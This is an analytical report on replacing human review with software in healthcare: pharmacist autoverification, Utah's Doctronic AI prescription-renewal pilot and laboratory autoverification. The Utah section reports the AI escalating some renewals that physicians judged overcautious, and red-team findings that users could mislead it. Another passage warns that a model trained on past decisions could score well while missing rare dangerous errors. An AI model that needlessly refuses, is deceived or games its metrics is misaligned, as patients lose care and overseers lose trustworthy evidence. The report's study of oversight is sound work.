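Ojha and colleagues report that pharmacists had approved 98.6% of the orders that passed the rules. Releasing every order would have given nearly the same rate, because pharmacists had approved 98.0% of all orders. The rules sent 5,911 orders, or 44% of the total, to a pharmacist. These included 166 of the 271 rejected orders, compared with about 120 expected in a random 44%.

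### What the 105 orders were

The rules look better in light of what the pharmacists changed. The paper lists 118 changes to the 105 orders, because 13 orders had two changes each.

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| Schedule | 51 |
| Duplicate order | 19 |
| Cancelled by the prescriber before verification | 14 |
| Different dispensing cabinet | 9 |
| Different product or form | 7 |
| Lower dose | 6 |
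| Laboratory or heart-tracing value | 5 |
| Cancelled by a pharmacist for no recorded reason | 5 |
| Patient no longer taking the drug | 1 |
| Higher dose | 1 |

According to the paper's text, scheduling accounted for 51 of the 118 changes (43%). The abstract gives the same 51 as a share of the 105 orders, which would be 49%. Typical scheduling changes moved pantoprazole to before meals or brought a first dose forward. In all 19 duplicate cases, the rules had detected the duplication but cancelled the order that the pharmacist kept, rather than the other one.

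The 18 changes in the last five rows of the table are the most likely to include a safety problem. Even if all 18 mattered, that would be about one in every 400 orders the rules passed. The six dose reductions clearly didn't matter much, since all of them lowered acetaminophen from 1,000 to 650 milligrams and the rules allowed both doses. Pharmacists made most of the changes involving test values after looking at heart tracings that were more than a week old or not yet final, while the rules considered only the past seven days. The researchers found no significant safety concern in any of the 105 changes, although the people who judged this were on the team that built the system.

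The 14 orders that prescribers cancelled themselves suggest a less obvious risk of autoverification. While an order waits for a pharmacist, the doctor has a little time to notice a mistake. If software releases the order at once, a nurse may give the drug before the doctor cancels it.

The results also differed greatly between drugs.

| Drug | Orders | Passed by the rules | Passed orders that counted as rejected | Rejected orders that the rules stopped |
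|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium chloride | 1,891 | 546 | 1 | 30 of 31 |
| Naloxone | 1,288 | 1,067 | 1 | 5 of 6 |
| Bisacodyl (a laxative) | 910 | 643 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| Pantoprazole | 1,083 | 611 | 26 | 27 of 53 |
| Acetaminophen | 2,744 | 1,378 | 50 | 52 of 102 |
| All ten drugs | 13,404 | 7,493 | 105 | 166 of 271 |

Acetaminophen and pantoprazole account for 76 of the 105 orders. For potassium chloride, which can stop the heart in overdose, the rules passed only 29% of orders but stopped nearly all the ones that pharmacists rejected. Even so, one rejected order among 546 is compatible with a true rejection rate of 1%, which is high for a drug this dangerous. Bisacodyl and naloxone look like better candidates for spot-checking, because pharmacists rarely changed those orders and a mistake would usually do less harm.

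### What the Mayo comparison could not detect

The study treats the pharmacist's decision as correct, but half of the reviews took ten seconds or less, and a quarter of the orders passed after four seconds or less. Some of those pharmacists may have already known the patient, and an order for a laxative may need only a glance. Still, nobody independently checked the 7,388 orders that both the pharmacist and the rules approved, so if both missed an error, the study counted the order as a success.

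Full review may not catch every problem. Between May 2024 and May 2025, Joint Commission inspectors recorded 223 findings that hospital staff had failed to clarify concerns with orders, according to the Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025). Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells drug-safety software, says surveys have also found active orders with unresolved duplicates in hospitals whose policies require a pharmacist's review.

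A shadow test could address this weakness by having a separate group of pharmacists re-examine a random sample of orders, including those on which everyone agreed. They would need the full patient record and more than ten seconds per order. The hospital needs this second review to compare the share of errors its regular pharmacists miss with the share the rules miss.

The Mayo test also suggests that the time saved would be modest. Ojha and colleagues estimate that releasing these orders without review would free 28.7 pharmacist hours a week across Mayo hospitals in several states, less than one full-time job. The true figure may be higher, because they multiplied the number of orders by the median review time, which gives little weight to long reviews. But the estimate leaves out the work of maintaining the rules. Programming them took only one to three hours per drug, but the researchers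 considered keeping them current with clinical practice the biggest challenge.

### Children's orders that bypassed review

The Mayo system left out children, as did Vanderbilt's "no" list, which applied only in its adult and psychiatric hospitals. The main evidence on children comes from a paediatric emergency department where most orders already bypassed pharmacists.

*Retrospective review for medication dose errors in pediatric emergency department medication orders* (Todd, Thompson and Russell, 2020) covered more than 46,000 orders placed over 12 months. Software had autoverified about 32,000 of them. Fewer than 1% of these were potentially wrong, and none of the errors led to identifiable harm. Of the potential errors, 90% were wrong doses, and the rest involved the wrong formulation or patient.

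This result is only somewhat reassuring. One per cent of 32,000 is 320, so there could have been around 300 errors in a year. Finding no harm among that many errors would still be compatible with an injury in one of every 100. "Identifiable" harm also includes only harm that someone recorded, and a child may go home from an emergency department before a problem appears.

Software should also be able to catch these errors. Doctors usually calculate a child's dose from body weight, so a rule could compare the two and send any order outside the usual range to a pharmacist. The hospital would keep the speed of autoverification for most orders and add a check where the errors are most common. The rule would fail if someone entered the wrong weight.

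### When two nurses check a dose

Once software releases an order, the nurse is often the last person who could stop it. For dangerous drugs, many hospitals require a second nurse to check the dose. There is little good evidence that this works, and how many errors it could prevent depends on whether the second nurse checks the dose independently.

Suppose each nurse catches 60% of wrong doses. If the second nurse works out the dose without seeing the first nurse's answer, together they could catch as many as 84%. If the second nurse only reads the first nurse's calculation and agrees with it, the total stays close to 60%. The quicker method is tempting on a busy ward, and the record shows two signatures either way.

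Having two nurses compare a syringe with the order is no better than a barcode scan for detecting an error in the order itself. In the paediatric department, the nurses could catch a wrong dose only by recalculating it from the child's weight. A second nurse therefore protects mainly against mistakes in preparing and giving a drug, and is a poor substitute for a pharmacist's review of the order.

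Until the end of 2025, accreditation rules required hospitals to have a safeguard against picking the wrong medicine if other staff fetched medicines after the pharmacy closed. The Joint Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2025) shows that the old rule gave an independent second check and barcode scanning as examples, so it treated a second person and a machine as alternatives. The 2026 replacement mentions neither and requires only that designated staff follow hospital policies and the law.

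### Rules that miss errors, and what AI might add

At the Shanghai hospital with the rule-based system described earlier, software released about 95% of outpatient and emergency prescriptions in 2024 without flagging them. Chinese regulations have made pharmacists primarily responsible for prescription review since 2018. Yet pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 of the 123,914 prescriptions that the software flagged, or 1.1%, according to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. If a pharmacist doesn't respond within 30 seconds, the system issues the prescription. This happened in about a fifth of the cases that reached a pharmacist.

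An old dose rule at the same hospital had probably let through thousands of questionable prescriptions for mometasone, a nasal spray. From January to March 2024, the hospital's software flagged two to four mometasone prescriptions a month for a wrong dose. In April, pharmacists revised the dose rules for children aged 3 to 11, and in May the software flagged 3,022. The hospital did not issue 85% of the mometasone prescriptions flagged that year, which suggests that most of the new warnings had merit, though some may have reflected confusion over whether a dose meant one nostril or both.

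Software can also direct pharmacists to the orders where their review is most useful. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* describes a study in which software selected high-risk and restricted drugs for review. The researchers estimated that over six months the reviews would have prevented 73 days of intensive care and saved €5.09 for every euro spent. That estimate doesn't show how many errors were in the orders the software didn't select.

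An AI system that reads free-text notes might do better than fixed rules, because a doctor's note might show why an unusual dose is right or that a normal dose is wrong. But AHRQ, whose literature search ended in April 2023, lists AI-based decision support under future research and gives no results for it.

Training such a system on pharmacists' past decisions, with rejected orders as examples of errors, would teach it their habits along with their safety judgments. Nearly half of the 105 orders in the Mayo data involved scheduling, and others involved a more convenient cabinet. An AI trained on decisions like these could score well while missing rare, dangerous errors. Developers would need pharmacists to label which past changes had prevented harm, and hospitals would need to test the system in shadow mode against a careful independent review.

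### What accreditors allow

*Changes in requirement for ED medication order review* reports that the Joint Commission's 2006 surveys found many emergency departments breaking its rule that pharmacists review medication orders in advance. The Commission then relaxed the rule, allowing pharmacists to review those orders afterward. Emergency departments had argued that waiting for a pharmacist slowed care and could itself be unsafe.

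The Joint Commission has been stricter about the rest of the hospital. *Medication Dispensing*, its guidance page last updated in August 2023, rejects any "blanket practice" of autoverifying selected medicines. It allows exceptions when a delay could harm the patient, or when a doctor or other licensed practitioner controls how the drug is ordered, prepared and given. In the second case, the practitioner's presence replaces the pharmacist's check. An AI agent that placed an order from outside the room would not provide that protection.

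That guidance relies on a rule that a pharmacist must review all medication orders, with limited exceptions. The Joint Commission removed the rule from its numbered requirements on January 1, 2026, explaining that a more direct requirement had replaced it or that its content had moved to the guide for inspectors. It also removed a neighbouring rule that listed what a reviewer must check in each order.

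Hospitals should still limit autoverification. The Joint Commission told them in October 2025 that the key concepts of medication management "remain the same" and that its expectations had not changed. It also kept the rule that pharmacists must later review every order placed while the pharmacy was closed. It would be odd to require this review for orders placed at night but not for daytime ones. Federal inspectors also ask whether the pharmacy routinely reviews orders before the first dose, and state pharmacy rules may be stricter.

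The ban on blanket autoverification therefore probably still stands, but the wording that supports it is less explicit. The Joint Commission's *Updated Accreditation Manual* (2025) now places the duty to resolve concerns about an order under a general requirement to handle drugs according to the law and accepted standards of practice. What counts as accepted practice could change if more hospitals autoverify more kinds of orders.

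A working group of the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists describes a "catch-22" in which regulators want evidence before they accept wider autoverification, but hospitals can't gather much evidence without using it. The group heard from the Joint Commission and federal officials, and studied the experience of Mayo and Advocate Health, another large hospital group. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the working group recommends agreeing on safeguards with state pharmacy boards, including reliable patient information and separate standards for high-risk drugs such as opioids.

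Shadow mode can provide some of the evidence while pharmacists still check every order, but it can't show whether doctors would order less carefully if they knew that no pharmacist would check. Hospitals whose pharmacies close at night could help answer that question. When their pharmacists review the night's orders, they could record which ones they would have changed and whether anyone was harmed. The comparison would be imperfect because another qualified staff member must check those orders during the night. But it would cover drugs that patients had actually received, and pharmacists already do these reviews.

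## Prescription renewals by AI in Utah

Utah has a written plan for moving AI prescription renewals from full review to spot-checking. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through an AI service called Doctronic, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Under the plan, physicians first check every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, then check every renewal afterward, and finally check only a sample.

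These patients live at home, and most take the medicine for months or years. The closest hospital equivalent is the refill desk, where outpatient clinic staff handle requests from patients whose prescriptions have run out.

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to renew a prescription. It made an exception for AI through its "regulatory sandbox", which lets the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend certain state rules while a company tests a new technology. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports exceptions to the rules on licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing.

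### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The state and the company signed the plan in October 2025, and its text is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A patient first proves their identity through an outside verification company, then photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. Software matches the name and reads the drug and dose. If either step fails, the request ends and the patient gets an email address for technical support. Otherwise, the system searches Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah.

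Suppose a patient wants another 90 days of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. The AI confirms the dose and why the patient takes the drug, and asks whether the drug is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers it to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

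Most of this information comes from the patient, so the interview is better at finding problems that patients can feel. Someone renewing lisinopril may feel well and honestly report that the drug is working while their blood pressure remains too high. Drug Topics (2026) reported the objection that Doctronic can't measure a patient's blood pressure, whereas a pharmacist can.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI approved the renewal and can refer it to one of the company's physicians. The system must also escalate a case automatically when the information conflicts or the case exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds". The agreement doesn't give those thresholds, so an outside reader can't tell which patients the AI would pass to a physician.

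### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after release |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Press accounts give different numbers from the signed text. Nonalgorithmic describes a review of the first 250 requests in each group of medicines, followed by another 1,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two. The signed text sets the number at 250 patients in total and requires a review of every renewal in phase two. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, but neither of the state's two long documents on the pilot, from April and May 2026, mentions a count per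 group. The April document also describes phase two as a clinician's review soon after the prescription goes out. The signed numbers are therefore more reliable, unless the state publishes an amendment.

The difference matters because the agreement covers 192 drugs, so 250 patients would average little more than one per drug. The drugs fall into nine classes, one of which contains five drugs that prevent blood clots. If the company counts 250 requests per class, physicians would check 2,250 requests before release, including 250 for those five drugs. If it counts 250 patients in total, physicians could finish phase one having reviewed requests from very few patients who take those five drugs.

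Physician review in phase three can also come too late. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and physicians review the sample monthly, so a patient with a 30-day supply may have taken every tablet before anyone reads the case.

### Benchmarks without pass marks

The agreement lists several benchmarks, including the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. In the later phases, the company also counts how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. But the agreement sets no pass mark for any of these benchmarks, so the AI would comply whether physicians agreed with it 80% or 99% of the time.

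The agreement also lacks a **reversal rule**, a condition fixed in advance that returns a decision from spot-checking to full review. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but officials would have to decide what counts as a bad result after seeing it, when a company and its customers already depend on the service.

Utah did set pass marks for a second renewal pilot, run by Legion Health. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must review Legion's first 250 requests before release, and the pilot advances only if they agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after release, and the required agreement rate rises to above 99%. Legion can move to monthly random samples only after meeting both thresholds. Meeting them would be weak evidence that serious harms are rare, since even 250 cases without a serious error are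 compatible with a rate of about one in 80. But the thresholds let an outsider check whether the company qualifies for the next phase.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewing them agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overcautious.

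Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but gives no number of cases. The table applies the reported percentages to 1,000 requests.

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, physician considered it appropriate | 193 |
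| AI escalated, physician considered it overcautious | 87 |

Without physician review, all 720 recommended renewals would have gone out. For 22 of them, two physicians in turn weren't satisfied with the information the AI had gathered. They might have approved these renewals once they had more information, so the 22 patients would not necessarily have come to harm. The company also rates the medical risk of each disagreement, and at about three months all the ratings were between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

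The 91% is a better guide than the 97%. A second physician apparently saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the AI's score but never lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first approved, they would probably have questioned some of those. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. To test that properly, two physicians would have to judge the same random sample independently, without seeing the AI's recommendation.

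Neither figure would meet the standard the state set for Legion, if the state counted agreement the same way in both pilots. Doctronic's list covers many more kinds of drug, which may make agreement harder to reach, but that is a reason to start with a shorter list rather than accept a lower rate.

The overcautious escalations take up physicians' time but are otherwise safe. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But for every 87 unnecessary escalations there were 193 that physicians considered justified, and with a looser threshold the system would probably approve some of both. The changed system would also differ from the one physicians reviewed in phase one. The agreement provides for continuous improvement of the AI but doesn't require the company to repeat a phase after a change.

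Later data suggest that the service saves less work than the 72% figure implies. According to data the company reported to the state, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests between January and September, or about a quarter. Nonalgorithmic cites these data, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. The 72% may cover only requests that reached a recommendation. Others could have ended earlier, for example because the patient gave up or the software couldn't read the label. A hospital estimating how much staff time such a system would save should base its estimate on all requests.

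### Why physicians' agreement is weak evidence of safety

The physicians who reviewed the AI's recommendations work with Doctronic, which needs good results to reach the next phase. They may well have judged every case honestly, but even a reviewer with no stake in the result would have had trouble finding some errors, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the physician would see no sign of a problem in the interview and approve the renewal. As in the Mayo Clinic's test, an error that both the AI and the physician missed would count as agreement.

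Automation bias could raise the agreement rate further if physicians see the AI's recommendation before they decide. The 91% agreement could therefore mean that the AI is usually right or that physicians usually go along with it. The company could estimate the effect of this bias by mixing some deliberately bad renewals into the physicians' queue and counting how many they catch.

Patient outcomes would be stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the paperwork. For a blood pressure drug, the state would want to know whether patients' blood pressure stayed under control and whether they had falls, kidney damage or hospital stays. It would also need to compare them with similar patients who renewed through a clinic. Some patients would have gone without their medicine if they couldn't renew it through the AI, so the AI could leave them better off even if it makes occasional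 mistakes.

So far, the state knows only about harm that someone reports. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who bled after an unsafe renewal would probably go to an emergency department and might never tell the company. The state acknowledged on its status page that it also lacked robust evidence of benefits at that point, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases.

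An outside "red team", which tries to make a system fail, also found potential vulnerabilities when users deliberately try to mislead the AI. The state concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. Agreement rates from ordinary requests don't measure the risk from deliberate deception.

### Blood thinners, flecainide and missing records

Not all routine renewals are low-risk. The signed drug list includes the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, as well as flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum*, dated May 6, 2026, proposed removing flecainide and adding conditions for several other drugs.

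For the anti-clotting drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. If the patient answered yes to any question, the case would go to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days. The patient would have to see a physician at about day 90, with a physician's review twice a year after that. Current laboratory results would have to be on file before a renewal was released. For chlorthalidone, which lowers blood pressure by making the kidneys remove more water and salt, the state wanted a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

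These conditions are sensible, but they weaken the state's defence of the list. In the same memorandum, the state argues that access to the patient's full health record would add only modest safety because the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. If apixaban and chlorthalidone need current blood tests, the AI must have some way to see the results. Surescripts shows what pharmacies dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show kidney function, blood pressure readings or a discharge summary that explains why a hospital stopped the drug.

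The state considered requiring the full record or a free telehealth visit but decided against it. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of the two and record the reason if they refuse. It argued that ordinary renewals also rely on limited information. Clinicians covering for a colleague often approve requests from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill based on their own records. A strict requirement would also exclude some of the people the service is meant for, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

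The comparison with existing practice is fair but, as the state admits, incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The state also concedes in its memorandum that a patient's earlier results matter most in long-term treatment, which is the kind Doctronic renews.

The state later told the medical board that it had removed one drug and improved the requirements on health records. The drug was probably flecainide, although the slides don't name it. Fierce Healthcare's later count of 191 drugs fits the removal of one.

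### The medical board's demand and the state's reply

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on April 20 recommending that the state suspend the program immediately. They had learned of the program only after it went live. They argued on medical grounds that a refill is also a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and ask whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

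The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician still reviewed every renewal before release. They also said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the AI asks about the matters the board had listed. They invited the board to review the pilot's data and help assess future proposals.

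The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well, because patients in phase one still had a physician's check. It is weaker on the board's underlying objection, which is about what happens when that check ends. Officials wrote that the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, but didn't say what result would show it. They promised random sampling in phase three, a detail missing from the agreement's description of the 5–10% review.

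Zach Boyd, the office's director, has since told Fierce Healthcare that the office set up a joint working group with the board. But in July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the five people overseeing the program were AI specialists, none of them a doctor.

The state also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The May memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The agreement shields a doctor from state discipline for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled, so if the company could also disclaim responsibility, an injured patient might have nobody to hold to account.

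### What a state can't waive

Utah can suspend its own rules, but the agreement leaves federal law in force. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised two questions about a newer Utah pilot that also apply to Doctronic: whether such a system is a medical device that needs federal permission before use, and whether federal law allows anyone but a licensed human to prescribe (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

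The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That allows the pilot to continue, but it isn't a finding that the system is safe or that federal law permits it. A hospital in another state doesn't have Utah's waiver or any assurance that the FDA would treat the hospital's system the same way.

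### The pilot at the end of 2026

Doctronic told reporters in July that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but its pilot was still in phase one in August, seven months after launch, and probably still was in early December. Nonalgorithmic's November account describes the later phases as part of the pilot's design. The agreement's original 12 months ended in October, but the service was still running in November, so the state has presumably granted the one extension the agreement allows.

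By August, the state had also started an independent review of the results. In November, Nonalgorithmic still described the 97% agreement rate and the absence of adverse events as the company's own figures, which suggests that the reviewers had not yet published their findings.

Utah has approved more pilots. Nolla Health's system, which started in September, issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews the cases daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women, but neither had begun by October 8. All three could eventually operate without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management,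 women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

Nolla's plan is in some ways more cautious than the renewal program, even though first prescriptions sound riskier than renewals. The AI can choose only from treatments the company has approved in advance, doesn't prescribe tablets, and excludes severe acne. Because there are so few treatments, reviewing 100 patients provides more evidence about each one than reviewing 250 patients spread over 192 drugs. Daily reviews also let a physician stop a bad prescription while most of the tube is unused.

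### What a hospital's refill desk could use

Hospitals are starting to take part in Utah's program. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state has signed contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test AI tools and report back.

A refill desk could adopt the sequence of phases almost unchanged, provided it counts cases separately for each group of drugs and sets pass marks in advance. As in Utah, it could also label AI-approved renewals so pharmacists can identify them, and give patients the right to ask for a physician. The questions about bleeding that the state proposed for patients on anticoagulants would be useful whether an AI or a nurse asks them.

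A hospital would usually not need the photograph of the pill bottle, because it has its own record of what its doctors prescribed. Its records would also solve much of Doctronic's information problem. For apixaban, the software could look up the latest kidney test instead of relying on the patient's memory, and escalate the request if the result is missing, old or abnormal. It could also escalate the request if a cardiologist's note or a discharge summary shows that someone stopped the drug. The hospital would still not know about care the patient received elsewhere unless the other provider shares its records.

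A hospital can also measure outcomes better. It can see whether patients later had abnormal blood tests, emergency visits or admissions, at least within its own system, and compare them with patients whose renewals a clinician handled. It could begin by measuring its current process, since the state found no precise national data on how carefully clinicians check each renewal. Pharmacists could re-examine a few hundred past renewals against the full record and count how many were approved despite an overdue test or a changed dose. If the clinic's staff missed many of these problems, an AI with access to the record might do better.

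But the case for taking risks is weaker at a hospital. Utah justifies its pilot partly by pointing to patients who have no doctor and might otherwise stop taking their medicine. People who use a hospital's refill desk already have a clinic, so the main gains would be shorter waits and less work for staff. Those gains could justify spot-checking renewals of a cholesterol drug for a patient whose clinic visits and tests are up to date, but not yet renewals of apixaban, which needs regular tests and can cause a fatal bleed if the dose is wrong.

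The Utah plan also offers little guidance for drugs ordered during a hospital stay. Renewals are meant for stable patients who should continue the same treatment, but a hospital patient's kidney function may change from one day to the next.

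## Laboratory results and cervical smears released without human review

Hospital laboratories have long released results that nobody has reviewed. By 1998 the FDA had allowed a machine to file some cervical smears as normal without anyone reading them, and in 2006 the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute published a guideline on autoverification of test results. A laboratory also makes a narrower decision than a pharmacist or a refill desk, because it decides whether a result can be trusted and a doctor then decides what to do about it.

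### One potassium result

*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the auto-verification rules at a 535-bed university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey, whose laboratory runs about 270,000 tests a month. The analyser sends each result to separate software, which applies all the rules at once. If a result breaks any rule, the software holds it for a specialist and shows which rule it broke.

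Suppose a patient has a potassium level of 4.6 mmol/L, up from 4.2 three weeks ago, and the laboratory's normal range is 3.5 to 5.1.

| Check | What would hold the result | This sample |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control | Control samples of known concentration give wrong readings | Controls correct |
| Analyser warnings | A clot, a fault or traces of the previous sample | None |
| Haemolysis | Burst red blood cells, which leak potassium | Below the limit |
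| Measuring range | A level the analyser can't measure reliably | Within range |
| Critical value | A level so dangerous that staff must notify the doctor | Not critical |
| Consistency | Other results that suggest a contaminated or delayed sample | Calcium and magnesium normal |
| Previous result | A change of more than 14.4% within 90 days | Up 9.5% |
| Release limits | A level outside the normal range | Within range |

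The software releases this result without anyone reading it. If the level had been 4.9, still within the normal range, the software would have held it because of the 16.7% rise. Such a rise might mean that the patient's kidneys are getting worse or that someone put the wrong name on the tube.

The consistency check can also help the specialist interpret a held result. Tubes for blood counts often contain EDTA, an additive that can carry potassium into a sample and bind its calcium, so a potassium level above 7 with low calcium may come from contamination. The critical-value rule would hold such a result anyway, but the contamination alert gives the specialist a reason to ask for a new sample before anyone treats the patient for high potassium they may not have.

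### How much change is too much

Laboratories call the comparison with the patient's previous result a delta check. At Çanakkale, the limit for each test comes from this formula:

limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(A² + P²)

A is how much the analyser's readings vary when it measures the same material repeatedly, and P is how much a healthy person's level naturally varies. Both are percentages. The √2 accounts for variation in both the old result and the new one. With the factor 1.96, about one in 20 stable patients will exceed the limit by chance, so the specialist will receive some false alarms by design.

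A looser limit saves work but lets more real changes through without review. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* used a 99% limit instead of a 95% one for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, which allowed a relative change of up to 8.5%. In 1,618 patients, HbA1c had moved by more than half a percentage point but stayed within that limit. A laboratory using the simpler half-point rule would have held all of those results for review.

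The original system at Zhongshan Hospital in China had 359 rules for 60 tests, according to *Combined strategy of knowledge-based rule selection and historical data percentile-based range determination*. Of these, 120 checked only whether the instrument could measure the result, and just four compared one test with another.

### How much the rules release, and what they miss

At Çanakkale, the software released 71.1% of results, but it released every result for only 21% of tubes, so a specialist still reviewed at least one result from nearly four in five tubes. One tube may supply 20 tests, and a healthy person has a 64% chance that at least one of 20 results will fall outside the normal range. The median time to a result fell from 47 to 41 minutes for emergency tests and from 80 to 68 minutes for routine ones.

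Thyroid tests are easier to release as a group. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* reports that software passed 77.8% of these tests after some adjustment and that the median time fell from 122.1 to 88.6 minutes.

None of these figures measures safety. Çinpolat couldn't calculate how many bad results the rules released, because nobody had compared the software's decision with a person's on every sample. While running the rules in shadow mode for about six months, the laboratory found that its release limits for salts such as potassium were too wide. It had set them slightly wider than the normal range to allow for measurement error. When unstable voltage and changes in the water supply shifted some results, the shifts were too small to fail the delta check, so the software kept approving the results until staff noticed the problem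 during manual review. The laboratory narrowed the limits, but Çinpolat still counts the lack of automatic monitoring across patients as a shortcoming. A laboratory that stopped reading normal results altogether would need such monitoring, or a regular sample of released results, to detect similar shifts.

Human review isn't very consistent either. In *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, Gül, Ozcan and colleagues (2022) compared their rules with the decisions of seven reviewers, and agreement ranged from minimal to moderate. The rules were the same for everyone, so the reviewers must also have differed among themselves.

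The clearest error figures come from *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* (Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, 2026), a study at a hospital in southern Thailand. The researchers classed 30.9% of 63,201 blood counts from 2024 as needing review, mostly because the analyser's white-cell breakdown differed too much from a manual count. They trained models on 80% of the counts and tested them on the rest. The table scales the results for the hospital's own rules and the best model to 1,000 counts, of which 309 needed review.

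| System | Released | Released but needed review | Held unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's existing rules | 349 | 34 | 376 |
| Model set to catch 95% | 578 | 15 | 128 |
| Model set to catch 97.5% | 484 | 8 | 215 |

About one in ten of the counts that the existing rules would release needed review. The model would be a large improvement, releasing more counts with fewer of these mistakes. However, it caught almost exactly 95% and 97.5% of the problem counts in the test data, which suggests that the researchers chose its cut-offs on those same data, so it could do somewhat worse on new samples. In these figures, a slightly inaccurate white-cell breakdown also counts as much as a missed blast cell, a possible sign of leukaemia. A laboratory would want to know how often each system catches blasts before relying on it.

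### The 10% rule for cervical smears

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a slide of cells from the cervix. A cytotechnologist searches it under a microscope for abnormal cells, and a pathologist reviews the slides that look abnormal. Most slides are negative. US federal rules require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists read as negative, unless one person does all the laboratory's work.

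The rule followed a scandal over poor laboratories in the 1980s. Intensive press coverage helped bring about the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, according to *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Regulators closed ten cytology laboratories between 1992 and 1994.

In CDC's example of how rescreening measures error, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides among 1,000, and a second reading of the other 980 finds five more. The first readers missed 5 of 25, or 20%. CDC considers a miss rate above 20% a possible sign of trouble and estimates that about 5% is the best people can achieve.

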